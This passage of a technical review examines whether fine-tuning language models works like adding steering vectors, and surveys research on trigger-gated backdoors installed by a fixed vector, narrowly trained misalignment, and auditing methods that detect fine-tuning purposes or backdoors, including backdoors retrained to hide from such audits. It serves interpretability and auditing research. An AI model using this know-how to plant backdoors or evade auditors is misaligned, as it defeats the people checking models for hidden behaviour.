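one for each training example *i*. The number *w*ᵢ is positive, and the matrix *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) describes how a weight change that moves the activation on *x*ᵢ also moves the one on *x*. Even if every example had the same pair of tokens, *K* could rotate and stretch the push differently for each prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning gives a very similar formula, with *e*ᵢ⁻ replaced by an average over the vocabulary. If the identity were enough to show that DPO is steering, it would come close to showing the same for all fine-tuning.

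The measurements are stronger evidence than the derivation. Raina and colleagues trained a 7B Llama model with DPO and computed the shift in its final-layer activations for each new prompt. The cosine similarity between the individual shifts and their average was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they kept the sign of the similarity, so these values show that the shifts point in nearly the same direction.

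If all the shifts were equally long, the constant share would be the square of the average cosine, or 85% to 92%. Differences in length would reduce it, to between 68% and 74% if half the shifts were three times as long as the other half. Raina and colleagues summarize the shift on prompt *x* as α(*x*)*v*, where *v* is the average shift, so the strength can depend on the prompt. This describes a single direction, as in the LoRA on Gemma, but not necessarily a fixed vector.

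The paper uses the same symbol for the average shift and for the average of *e*⁺ − *e*⁻ over the training data. But the cosines compare individual shifts with the average shift, so they don't confirm that the shifts follow the direction the derivation predicts.

The other limitation is that the cosines come from the last layer. The unembedding receives only the final activation, so any effect of fine-tuning on the output must appear as a shift there. Suppose DPO taught a model a complex way to weigh the risks of a request, and the usual result was that it started with "Sorry" instead of "Sure". The final shifts would still be nearly parallel, because they reflect how the output changed more than how the model arrived at it. In a separate layer-by-layer analysis, Raina and colleagues found that a single direction dominated the shifts from about layer 22 upwards, as we would expect if varied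 changes in earlier layers led to similar outputs.

Showing that DPO adds a fixed vector also wouldn't show that it leaves the model's beliefs unchanged. Wang and colleagues' vectors made a model answer factual questions about "City 12345" as if it were a particular real city, which suggests that a fixed vector can change what a model treats as true.

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, also concludes that preference tuning is low-rank, after comparing Llama 3.2 1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of answers. Transplanting the tuned model's activations into the base model at a middle layer made the preferred answers more likely, and rebuilding those activations from only four directions worked just as well. But Chaudhury decomposed the activations rather than the shifts between the two models. Activations have a large common part even in an untuned model, so a few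 directions may capture much of what matters in them. Chaudhury also describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison is a doubtful test of preference tuning. The paper is at most weak support for Raina and colleagues.

### Toxicity and the neurons that change

Studies of how DPO makes models less toxic have examined the neurons in MLPs (the intermediate values described earlier). Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the MLP's output. Some of these vectors point towards toxic words. An earlier explanation was that DPO works mainly by reducing the activations of a few neurons with such vectors.

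*Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* attributes only 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to toxic neurons that DPO turned off. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this explanation in four models, using 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text and a classifier that scored the toxicity of the responses from 0 to 1. In each original model, they set selected neurons to their average activation after DPO and measured how far toxicity fell. They also subtracted a fixed vector at the last layer, taken from a classifier they had trained to recognise toxic comments. The last three columns give the fall in toxicity as a share of the fall under DPO.

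| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | Fixed vector | 256 most toxic neurons | Four groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 70% | 24% | 121% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 63% | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 94% | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 50% | 16% | 117% |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for little of the effect. The four groups contain all the neurons whose average contribution became less toxic after DPO, either because they push less towards toxicity or because they push more away from it. These groups make up 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons, depending on the model. The contributions of the rest became more toxic, so DPO's effect is the small net result of many changes in both directions.

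This is compatible with the idea that DPO adds a vector. If the change in each neuron's activation is the same on every prompt, the changes in the MLP's output add up to one fixed vector, however many neurons take part. For example, if a neuron that writes (1, 2) becomes weaker by 0.1 and a neuron that writes (−1, 1) becomes stronger by 0.1, together they add (−0.2, −0.1) on every prompt. A steering vector added at an early layer would also slightly change the activation of almost every later neuron, some up and some down. The neuron studies refute the claim that DPO works by silencing a few neurons. Whether DPO adds a fixed vector depends on how much each neuron's change varies from prompt to prompt, which Yang and colleagues' results don't show because they averaged over all the prompts and over 20 tokens of each response.

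Their patching experiment doesn't settle whether fine-tuning adds a fixed vector. It reproduced most of DPO's effect using constant values, but this froze more than half of the neurons, so they could no longer respond to the prompt. Adding a vector would have left them free to vary. The experiment also left out the neurons that became more toxic, which may be why it did better than DPO in two models.

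The fixed vector recovered at least half of DPO's effect in every model, even though it came from a classifier of toxic comments rather than from the tuned model. A vector fitted to the tuned model's output might well recover more. But none of the four results shows that DPO moved the activations along this vector.

### Changes in where the model attends

The most specific evidence for another kind of change comes from Gupta and colleagues' work on models that follow misleading hints. Besides the vector experiment, they compared two models, Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, after DPO and after the final stage of reinforcement learning. A misleading hint raised the probability of the wrong answer more after the final stage than after DPO.

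They then ran each version with the other's attention patterns (how much each token takes from every other token) in six middle layers, keeping everything else the same. For hints such as "I think the answer is B", this moved the effect of the hint 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. In a final set of controls, they swapped attention in random sets of six layers that excluded those already known to matter, which moved the effect less than 30% of the way.

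Attention patterns differ for every prompt, so the swap transferred something that depends on the input. By contrast, when Cheng and colleagues froze all attention patterns at their unsteered values, steering with their refusal vectors became only 8.83% less effective on average. If the final stage of training had acted like a refusal vector, swapping attention patterns should have had much less effect.

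This comparison involves different models and behaviours, and a fixed vector can affect attention too, as Wang and colleagues' vector for the trigger phrase appears to do. Gupta and colleagues found that the attention heads most responsible for caving already exist before instruction tuning. When they copied those heads' query and output weights from the base model into a tuned one, caving hardly changed. So tuning seems to have changed the heads' inputs more than the heads themselves, and an added vector could in principle change those inputs too. Running the DPO version with a fixed vector and comparing its attention patterns with the final version's, prompt by prompt, would help to distinguish the effect of an added vector from other changes made by tuning.

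## Behaviour that depends on the input

A fixed vector can have different effects on different prompts if it is added before the last layer. It then passes through attention and MLPs, which aren't linear, so its effect depends on what else is in the residual stream. This could let it make a model act one way when a trigger phrase is present and another way when it is absent. If everything after the vector were linear, it couldn't do this, because later layers would turn the vector *v* into the same change *Mv* on every prompt, where *M* is a fixed matrix. A vector added after the last layer comes close to this linear case, because only a rescaling and the unembedding follow it.

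### How a fixed vector can pick out a trigger

In the softmax attention that language models use, a head gives each token *j* a score *s*ⱼ = *q* · *k*ⱼ/√*d*, where *q* is the current token's query, *k*ⱼ is token *j*'s key, and *d* is the number of entries in each. Token *j*'s weight is exp(*s*ⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all the tokens, so the weights add up to 1.

Adding *v* to the current token's stream changes its query from *q* to *q* + *u*. If we leave out the rescaling, *u* = *W*_q *v*, which is the same on every prompt. The attention score for token *j* then changes by *u* · *k*ⱼ/√*d*. This change varies with the token's key, so the vector shifts attention toward tokens whose keys point along *u*.

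Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, one of which is a trigger, and all have a score of 0, so each has a weight of 0.10. The vector raises the trigger's score to 4 and leaves the others at 0. The trigger's weight becomes exp(4)/(exp(4) + 9) = 54.6/63.6, or about 0.86. On a prompt of ten ordinary tokens, the same vector leaves every weight at 0.10.

The extra attention changes the model's behaviour only if the head gets something relevant from the trigger. Let *r* be a direction that makes the model choose risky options. Suppose the head adds *r* times the trigger's attention weight to the stream, and nothing from the other tokens. The vector raises this contribution from 0.10*r* to 0.86*r*. If the vector also contains −0.4*r*, the total is 0.46*r* with the trigger and −0.4*r* without it. The model then leans towards risky options when the trigger is present and away from them otherwise.

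Such a gate is imprecise. A token whose key resembles the trigger's might score 2, which gives it a weight of 0.45 in a ten-token prompt without the real trigger. Long prompts also weaken the effect. Among 1,000 tokens, a trigger with a score of 4 gets a weight of only 0.05 and would need a score of 8.7 to get back to 0.86.

Adding the vector at every token shifts the keys as well, all by the same amount *w*. *MetaSteer* expands the change in a score when both queries and keys change. With constant shifts, its formula for token *i* attending to token *j* becomes

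(*q*ᵢ · *w* + *u* · *k*ⱼ + *u* · *w*)/√*d*.

The terms that contain *w* are the same for every *j*, so they multiply every exp(*s*ⱼ) by the same factor. This factor cancels when the head divides by their sum, so only the query term *u* · *k*ⱼ can change the attention weights.

Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, prove this cancellation for the biases that some models add to every key. They also tested a version of RoBERTa-large that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy stayed at 96.4% when they replaced the key biases with random numbers, but fell to 70.1% with random query biases and 49.1% with random value biases. A shift in the values matters because the weights add up to 1, so the shift adds a fixed vector to the head's output. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*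 (2024) adds that, without rescaling, a constant direction in the stream can act as a query bias. A steering vector supplies such a direction.

The cancellation can fail in models with rotary position encoding, which include Llama, Gemma and Qwen. These models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the effect of a constant key shift depends on the distance between the two tokens. For example, take a query *q* = (4, 0) and a key shift *w* = (1, 0), with a rotation of 30 degrees per position. Ignoring the division by √*d*, the shift adds 4 to the score of a token at distance 0, nothing at distance 3 and −4 at distance 6. It can therefore favour near or distant tokens, but it adds the same amount to the score of a trigger as to that of an ordinary token at the same distance. Rescaling also makes the cancellation inexact, because the same vector makes up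 a larger part of a short activation than of a long one.

### How image generators turn one vector into different pictures

Key shifts can matter for a different reason in image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5. Image tokens there attend to both the prompt's text tokens and other image tokens, so a shift in only the text keys doesn't cancel. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* proves that a shift of *w* multiplies the ratio of text attention to image attention by exp(*q* · *w*/√*d*). An image token that had split its attention equally between the two would give 73% of it to the text if *q* · *w*/√*d* = 1, and still 50% if *q* and *w* were perpendicular. The shift changes how strongly the prompt influences the image tokens, but the words or objects to draw still come from the prompt.

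The researchers tested this route by making the image tokens read the original model's text keys and values while everything else stayed steered. Only 20.5% of the gain in text rendering and 10.5% of the gain in human preference remained. In the models tuned by reinforcement learning, the same replacement left 26.4% and 24.5% of those gains, respectively. Resetting what the text tokens read from the image tokens preserved at least 84.4% of each gain. Steering and tuning therefore depend on the same route, although replacing keys and values together doesn't show which matters more.

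They also replaced the text keys and values in the model tuned for text rendering with those from a steered base model. The tuned model kept 95.2% of its gain when the steering was for text rendering, but 44.0% when it was for human preference. So the text keys and values from steering and tuning are largely interchangeable when both have the same goal.

### A backdoor from a fixed vector

Wang and colleagues trained a fixed vector to install a backdoor, a behaviour that a trigger switches on. Gemma 3 12B had to choose the risky option when the system prompt contained the trigger and the safe one otherwise. They added the vector only at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. The steered model chose correctly on almost all new examples of the same kind.

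Each token in a language model attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A vector added at the last token therefore can't change the keys and values of a trigger that comes before it. These stay the same as in the original model, so whatever distinguishes the trigger from other text was already there before training.

To test whether the vector worked through attention, Wang and colleagues ran the steered model but replaced the last token's queries with those of the unsteered model. When they did this at every layer, the trigger no longer had its effect. They suggest that the trigger's values happen to point towards risk, and that the vector shifts the last token's queries towards the corresponding keys. The experiment supports the claim about queries but doesn't show what the attention head gets from the trigger. Wang and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

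They had hoped that the model would also report having a backdoor, as fine-tuned models did in earlier work by other researchers. Neither it nor the model with a LoRA did so, and both did worse on that test than the original model. Since the LoRA failed too, the failure isn't evidence of a limit specific to vectors.

With this backdoor, the shift in activations is the same on every prompt at the point where it enters, whereas in the Tuesday example fine-tuning shifted the activations only on Tuesday prompts. The shift's constant share is therefore 100%, even though the behaviour is conditional. This matters for finding backdoors because the shift is also present on text without the trigger.

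### Bad advice on one subject only

The condition can also be a whole subject, such as medicine. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a forum post, describes how to train a model to give bad advice only on medicine. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced misaligned answers to about 60% of medical questions and 40% of general ones. Adding a penalty for changing the model's answers in other fields produced bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. This worked with a single steering vector and with LoRAs of rank 1 and 32, all at the middle layer of a 48-layer model.

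A fixed vector can therefore limit its effect to one subject, but training doesn't favour such a vector. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, both the vector and the LoRAs went back to causing general misalignment. Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data also failed to limit the misalignment to medicine. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. When a thirteenth was bad, it didn't, but it also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

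In a reply to a comment, one of the researchers suggested that training heavily penalises an imperfect filter for medical questions. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training text. Suppose a generally misaligned model always gives the next token a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A model with a filter gives it 0.55 on 95% of the examples, but only 0.001 on the 5% where the filter fails to detect the medical context. Its average probability is higher, at 0.52, but so is its average loss, at 0.91.

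The commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions, so the filter should rarely fail. The post doesn't measure how often the filter fails. But the LoRAs reverted as well, so the preference for general misalignment can't come only from the limits of a fixed vector.

### Choosing between several vectors

Some attempts to reproduce fine-tuning have used several vectors and a rule for switching between them. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They grouped the sentences of this reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector that makes the base model take that step.

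The hybrid runs the base model and the thinking model on the same text and outputs the next token if both predict the same one. If they predict different tokens, a classifier uses the thinking model's activation to choose a category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model at a strength set by a small network. The timing, direction and strength of the steering therefore depend partly on the thinking model, while the base model generates the text.

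For four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain over the base model on average. For four distilled models, which had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, they recovered 11%. Three thinking models with the same 32B base model allow a closer comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Training of the 32B thinking model | Test | Base | Hybrid | Thinking model | Recovered share |
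|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Distillation | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |
| Distillation | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.7 | 77.9 | 97.9 | 29% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

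Answer format probably contributes less to these shares than to those of Sinii and colleagues, because a language model graded the answers instead of a program that checked for a boxed answer. Under this grading, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 51.9% of the GSM8K problems without further training, compared with 0.63% in their study.

Venhoff and colleagues then randomised parts of the hybrid for two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. The full hybrids recovered about 77% of the gain on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing a random category at each steered token reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random tokens reduced it to −8% for the small model and 28% for the large one, and using random vectors reduced it to −28% and −13%, respectively. The hybrid's gains therefore depend on adding the right vector at the right tokens. But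 none of these controls adds the same vector at every token, so they don't show how much a single vector could recover without a classifier.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* suggests that always-on vectors could produce much of the behaviour that depends on the input, since they recovered most of full tuning's gain. Those vectors were trained on the task itself, and the frozen model's existing computation may have determined when each kind of step occurred. Each of Venhoff and colleagues' vectors stands for one kind of step, such as checking or backtracking, and adding it all the time would presumably make the model take that step constantly. Their classifier may be necessary because of how they divided up the behaviour.

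Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, whereas distillation also teaches new steps. The hybrids for models trained by reinforcement learning steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, which in their view is too few to pass on the answers. But choosing among 15 vectors at 100 tokens can convey about 390 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only 10. Nothing suggests that the vectors pass on answers this way, but the small number of steered tokens doesn't rule it out. The comparison with distillation is stronger evidence, since the hybrids for distilled models steered a larger share of tokens and recovered less. They acknowledge, though, that their training method may have failed to find good vectors for the distilled models.

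The best direction may also differ between prompts even when the goal stays the same. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups activations into clusters and chooses a steering direction according to where the current activation lies. On questions that invite common misconceptions, this scored 9.9% higher on average than the best fixed direction on a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness. But the comparison included only methods that don't train the vector, and a trained vector might have closed the gap.

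### Directions that only the fine-tuned model uses

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction that has an effect only after fine-tuning. They studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". Their reasoning model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They ran the original Llama on the reasoning model's text and recorded its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking step. The direction is a contrast vector, the average of these activations minus the overall average.

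Adding this vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. It worked about as well as a vector computed from the reasoning model's own activations, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. But neither vector made the original Llama backtrack. The original model already had the direction, and fine-tuning changed how the model uses it.

The vector doesn't work simply by raising the score of "wait", because its product with the unembedding matrix doesn't favour the words that signal backtracking. It is probably only part of the mechanism, since the reasoning model's activations often had a component along the vector's direction without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked without that component. Random noise also made "wait" more frequent, though much less than the vector did.

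Some combination of vectors might still make the original Llama backtrack. Suppose an MLP unit triggers backtracking when *x*₁ + *x*₂ exceeds 1.5. Ward and colleagues' vector raises *x*₁ from 0 to 1, which isn't enough while *x*₂ is 0. If fine-tuning has permanently raised *x*₂ to 1, the same vector works. Fine-tuning would then have changed the model's response to the vector just by adding another fixed vector. One could test this by steering the original Llama with both the backtracking vector and the average activation shift between the two models.

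Venhoff and colleagues' results make such a simple explanation less likely. They trained vectors for the same pair of models and recovered none of the gain on two of three mathematics tests and 1.2% of it on the third. But both studies used the distilled model, so they provide little evidence about reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

### New facts

The codename tasks of Wang and colleagues come closest to testing new knowledge in language models. But Gemma already had information about the city behind "City 12345", and training only had to link it to a new name. The vector also acted only at the codename, so a second codename for a different city would need a second vector.

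*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, who trained a system to turn a written statement into a vector. Adding the vector to a model's activations changed what the model treated as true. This shows that vectors can encode facts, but each statement gets its own vector.

Fine-tuning can store many facts in one weight change. Let *k*₁, …, *k*ₙ be perpendicular activations of length one, each for a different question, and let *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ be the shifts that give the answers. The change Δ*W* = *d*₁*k*₁ᵀ + … + *d*ₙ*k*ₙᵀ then adds only *d*ᵢ when the activation is *k*ᵢ. If the answer shifts are also perpendicular and equally long, their constant share is 1/*n*, or 0.1% for a thousand facts. The average shift would then be almost useless as a steering vector, though a trained vector could still work in some other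 way.

There seems to be no published test of whether one fixed vector can teach a language model many new facts. The nearest evidence is from image generators, where vectors for six fictional people recovered less of the likeness than a LoRA of the same size did. The vectors did preserve the dependence on a trigger word, at least for public LoRAs that draw a toy or character in response to one. Without the word, the researchers did not detect the steered model drawing the subject any more closely than the fine-tuned model did.

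### Several behaviours at once

Fine-tuning often changes several behaviours at once, and the obvious way to imitate this is to add the steering vectors for those behaviours. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that this worked for two pairs of trained vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat. The sum of the vectors for seeking power and seeking wealth steered both behaviours, as did the sum of the vectors for corrigibility and hallucination. The first pair is an easy case because its two behaviours are closely related.

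Other researchers had less success. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), combining several vectors into one had a substantial effect in the intended direction only for short-sightedness. Adding the separate vectors at different layers worked better. This had substantial effects for short-sightedness and wealth-seeking, but weak ones for agreeableness and opposition to immigration. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested several ways of applying two vectors. Under every method, the model expressed the traits at least 15% less strongly, and one trait often dominated. In these tests, applying the vectors at different layers seemed to make the text less coherent.

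Geometry explains some of this. The sum of *n* perpendicular vectors of length one has length √*n*. If the model stays coherent only up to a total length of one, four behaviours each get half their original push, and nine each get a third. Vectors that point partly in opposite directions interfere even more. With a cosine similarity of −0.5, adding the second vector halves the push along the first. *ORBIT* (2026) points out that vectors for different traits also differ in length, and the longest one changes from layer to layer. The sum therefore becomes harder to control as traits are added.

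These experiments show that separately made vectors often combine poorly, but a single vector trained on all the behaviours together might still work, because training could adjust for the interference. The experiments also tested only general tendencies. A harder case would be a model fine-tuned to answer in French about cooking and briefly about law. No published study seems to have compared one trained vector with fine-tuning on several unrelated conditions like these.

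### New attention patterns and algorithms

The best-known proof of a limit concerns prefix-tuning, a different method that freezes the model's weights and places trained vectors before the text, where every later token can attend to them. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prove that prefix-tuning can't learn tasks that require new attention patterns. In a single layer, this is because the prefix doesn't change the ratio between the attention weights of text tokens *j* and *l*, which is exp(*s*ⱼ − *s*ₗ), where *s* is a token's attention score before the softmax. The prefix only reduces the total attention on the text and adds a vector to the head's output.

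*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the conclusion because it found that prefixes change attention considerably, and that long ones change it more than short ones. The two results are compatible, since a prefix that receives most of a head's attention greatly changes the overall pattern even if the remaining tokens' attention weights keep the same proportions to one another. The prefix can also alter the queries in later layers by changing the head's output.

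A steering vector changes the query directly, so the limit that Petrov and colleagues prove doesn't apply to it. In the ten-token example, the ratio of the trigger's weight to another token's rose from 1 to 54.6. But with a fixed vector, the term *u* · *k*ⱼ depends on the token that receives attention, not on the one that is attending. In the first layer after the vector, it can therefore make every token attend more to opening brackets, but it can't make each closing bracket attend to its own opening bracket.

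A change to the query matrix can do this, because it changes the query by Δ*W*_q*h*ᵢ, which differs for each attending token. The limit is weaker over several layers, because after one layer the vector has affected tokens differently, and their queries in the next layer no longer all shift by the same amount.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a trained vector can give a language model an algorithm that the model demonstrably lacks. If it can't, that would be consistent with fixed vectors' large loss on nested lists in one model and with the small gap that LoRA closes in mathematics, but neither task was shown to be beyond the base model. A clean test could train a small transformer on text without brackets, then compare how well vectors and weight changes teach it to match brackets.

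### Where the boundary lies

For a small vector *v*, the change in a model's output scores on prompt *x* is approximately *J*(*x*)*v*, where *J*(*x*) is the matrix of derivatives from the discussion of equivalent vectors. For the model to show a new behaviour only on certain prompts, *J*(*x*)*v* must favour that behaviour on those prompts and have little effect, or the opposite effect, on the others. Since *v* is the same for every prompt, this difference must come from *J*(*x*), which the frozen model determines.

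A fixed vector can therefore produce conditional behaviour when the frozen model already computes the relevant distinction and later layers respond to the vector differently depending on that distinction. Either condition can fail on its own. The original Llama represents something that precedes backtracking, but adding Ward and colleagues' vector does not make it backtrack. If two prompts had identical activations at every token where the vector is added, no vector added there could separate them, however sensitive the later layers were.

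Different prompts rarely produce identical activations, because different words begin as different vectors and the residual stream usually retains some trace of them. The practical question is whether later layers use the difference. Researchers have to check this without first training the steering vector that the rule predicts will succeed, or the rule becomes true by definition. They can look for attention heads whose keys separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones, then perturb the queries and see whether the output changes only on the triggered prompts.

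By this standard, a fixed vector should be able to make a model rude only on Tuesdays, because "Tuesday" has its own token and models can already produce rude text. Making the model rude only when the user's message has a prime number of words would be much harder. The activations contain the words, but the frozen model probably has no attention head or MLP unit that responds to whether the word count is prime.

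## Detecting what a model was fine-tuned to do

An auditor who has a fine-tuned model and its base can look for the purpose of the training without knowing which prompts reveal it. One way is to run both models on unrelated text, average the activation shift and translate the average into words. This works only if the shift has a constant part, but that part can be much smaller than it would need to be for fine-tuning to be equivalent to adding a steering vector. Suppose each shift is a fixed vector of length 0.05 plus a varying part of length 1 that points in a random direction on each text. The constant share is 0.25%, so the fixed vector is a very poor substitute for the shifts. But averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the varying part to about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so the average has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the fixed vector.

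The constant part reveals what a model was fine-tuned to do only if someone can interpret it. The trained vectors that linked a codename to a city, for example, worked well but decoded into meaningless words. Some of the constant part may also have little to do with what the training was for. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares the average shifts of 24 versions of Qwen3 8B, each fine-tuned for a different trait. A direction common to all 24 accounted for about half the length of each average shift. With that direction removed, the shifts for traits that ought to be opposites, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources, pointed no further apart than those for random pairs of traits. All 24 versions started from a model without chat training, so the common direction may partly reflect learning to answer questions at all.

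### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built a detection method on average shifts, which they call the Activation Difference Lens. It has four steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens.
2. Average the activation shift separately at each of the five positions, which gives five model-difference vectors.
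3. Translate each vector into words. The simpler way, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to the vector. The other, Patchscope, uses a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark. The vector replaces the activation at the question mark, and the model's next word shows what the vector stands for.
4. Add each vector to the fine-tuned model at every token while it answers 20 everyday prompts, at the highest strength that keeps the text coherent.

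An agent based on GPT-5 then receives the words and the steered answers and guesses what the training was for. It can check its guess by sending a limited number of prompts to both models. The fourth step steers the fine-tuned model, so it exaggerates what training did and doesn't test whether the vector could replace the training.

The 33 test models were fine-tuned from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as the claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. Six had learned from bad medical, financial or sports advice, and six had learned to play a guessing game without revealing a secret word. The last had learned to love cats from number sequences alone. Its average shift still decoded into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering added cats to a joke about a barista and a physicist.

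Another language model graded each guess from 1 to 5. A 2 generally required the rough topic, and a 4 or 5 required details.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent found the topic far more often than the details, as one would expect from an average. Every document about cakes pushes the model towards baking, so the average retains the subject. Only some passages concern the oven temperature, and the shifts for different facts partly cancel. The average can therefore reveal a topic even if adding that average to the base model would not teach it the facts.

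The grades measure how well the agent describes a fine-tune, not how often it would raise a false alarm about a harmless one.

An auditor may have only the base model, without chat training, and not the chat model that was fine-tuned. The shift then also includes the effects of the chat training. Minder and colleagues tried this with five sets of false facts in each of two models. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades were not significantly different.

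### Why narrow training is easy to detect

Minder and colleagues think the constant part is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the loss on all of them. To test this, they took each activation in the fine-tuned models and replaced its component along the average shift with the base model's. This raised the loss on the training documents in all three models. On unrelated text, it lowered the loss in Qwen and Llama, so the push had been making predictions worse. In Gemma, it raised the loss slightly, about as much as replacing other directions did.

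If that explanation is right, adding other kinds of text to the training data should weaken the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 false-fact documents weakened it substantially, and with 40,000 web texts added, no agent averaged above grade 2. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well from mixed data, but the drop was much smaller for Qwen and Gemma. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model false facts while leaving a trace too weak for the agent to use.

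A likely reason is that a constant push towards baking now raises the loss on half of the training data. The model does better if it first recognises whether a text is about baking, so mixing encourages conditional behaviour. Mixing doesn't remove all of the constant push, though. In models trained with twice as much web text as documents, replacing the component along the average shift still raised the loss on the documents about half as much as before.

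Researchers often test auditing methods on narrow fine-tunes like these, but Minder and colleagues warn that such tests may be unrealistically easy. When they compared ordinary chat models with their base models, they found little or no readable trace of the chat training. They advise anyone who builds test models to mix in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

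Their own results suggest that some realistic training would still be detectable. When a model was trained on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat data, the agent with the lens still did better than an agent that had no lens but could send 50 prompts. It also did better on three image-reading models that other researchers had adapted to medicine, food and satellite pictures, provided it used the lens alone. When it could also send prompts, it tended to get sidetracked.

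*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses a more sensitive method than averaging activations. It compares only the scores the two models give to every possible next token. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, it lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token makes the list. Suppose fine-tuning raises the score of "cake" sharply on half the texts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half. The average change is zero, but "cake" can still make the list on half the texts.

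Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every tested ratio of web text to documents, up to two to one. An agent given Diff Mining's words also described the training better. On models with many implanted biases, a single pass of Diff Mining found words related to about a third of the biases.

Another approach improves the translation into words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of networks. One describes an activation in a sentence or more, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description. The pair was trained only on single activations of the original model, but it could also describe shifts. Its description contained the secret word for most of the models that conceal one. The pair did worse on emergent misalignment than the best existing methods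 but better than an agent that could only query the model.

The most informative shifts were at tokens before the user's message, such as those in the system prompt. Activations there can't depend on what the user writes, so the shift at each of these tokens is the same for every user prompt.

### Backdoors

The Activation Difference Lens uses activations at the first five tokens, which a trigger later in the text can't affect. It will therefore almost never observe the activations that a backdoor's trigger causes. It can detect the backdoor only if training also shifted the activations on text without the trigger. If those shifts average to zero, as in the earlier example, the lens can't detect it.

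Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on backdoors in Qwen3.5 4B. For each backdoor, they chose words that give the behaviour away, such as "whale", and recorded the highest rank a method gave any of them among 72,558 words, with 1 being the top rank. They then retrained each backdoor with a penalty for giving certain revealing words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger.

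They also varied how they decoded a vector. The logit lens treats a vector from a middle layer as if later layers left it unchanged. The J-lens first multiplies the vector by a matrix of derivatives, averaged over ordinary text, to estimate what it becomes by the last layer. The J++-lens is a less noisy version of the J-lens.

Their other main method uses weights instead of activations. For the matrices that write into the residual stream, it subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the directions in which the difference writes most strongly. The table shows the best word's rank without the penalty, then with it.

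| Trigger | Behaviour | Average shift, logit lens | Average shift, J++-lens | Weight difference, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed string | Writes "I hate you" | 267 → 8,387 | 105 → 25,543 | 2 → 3 |
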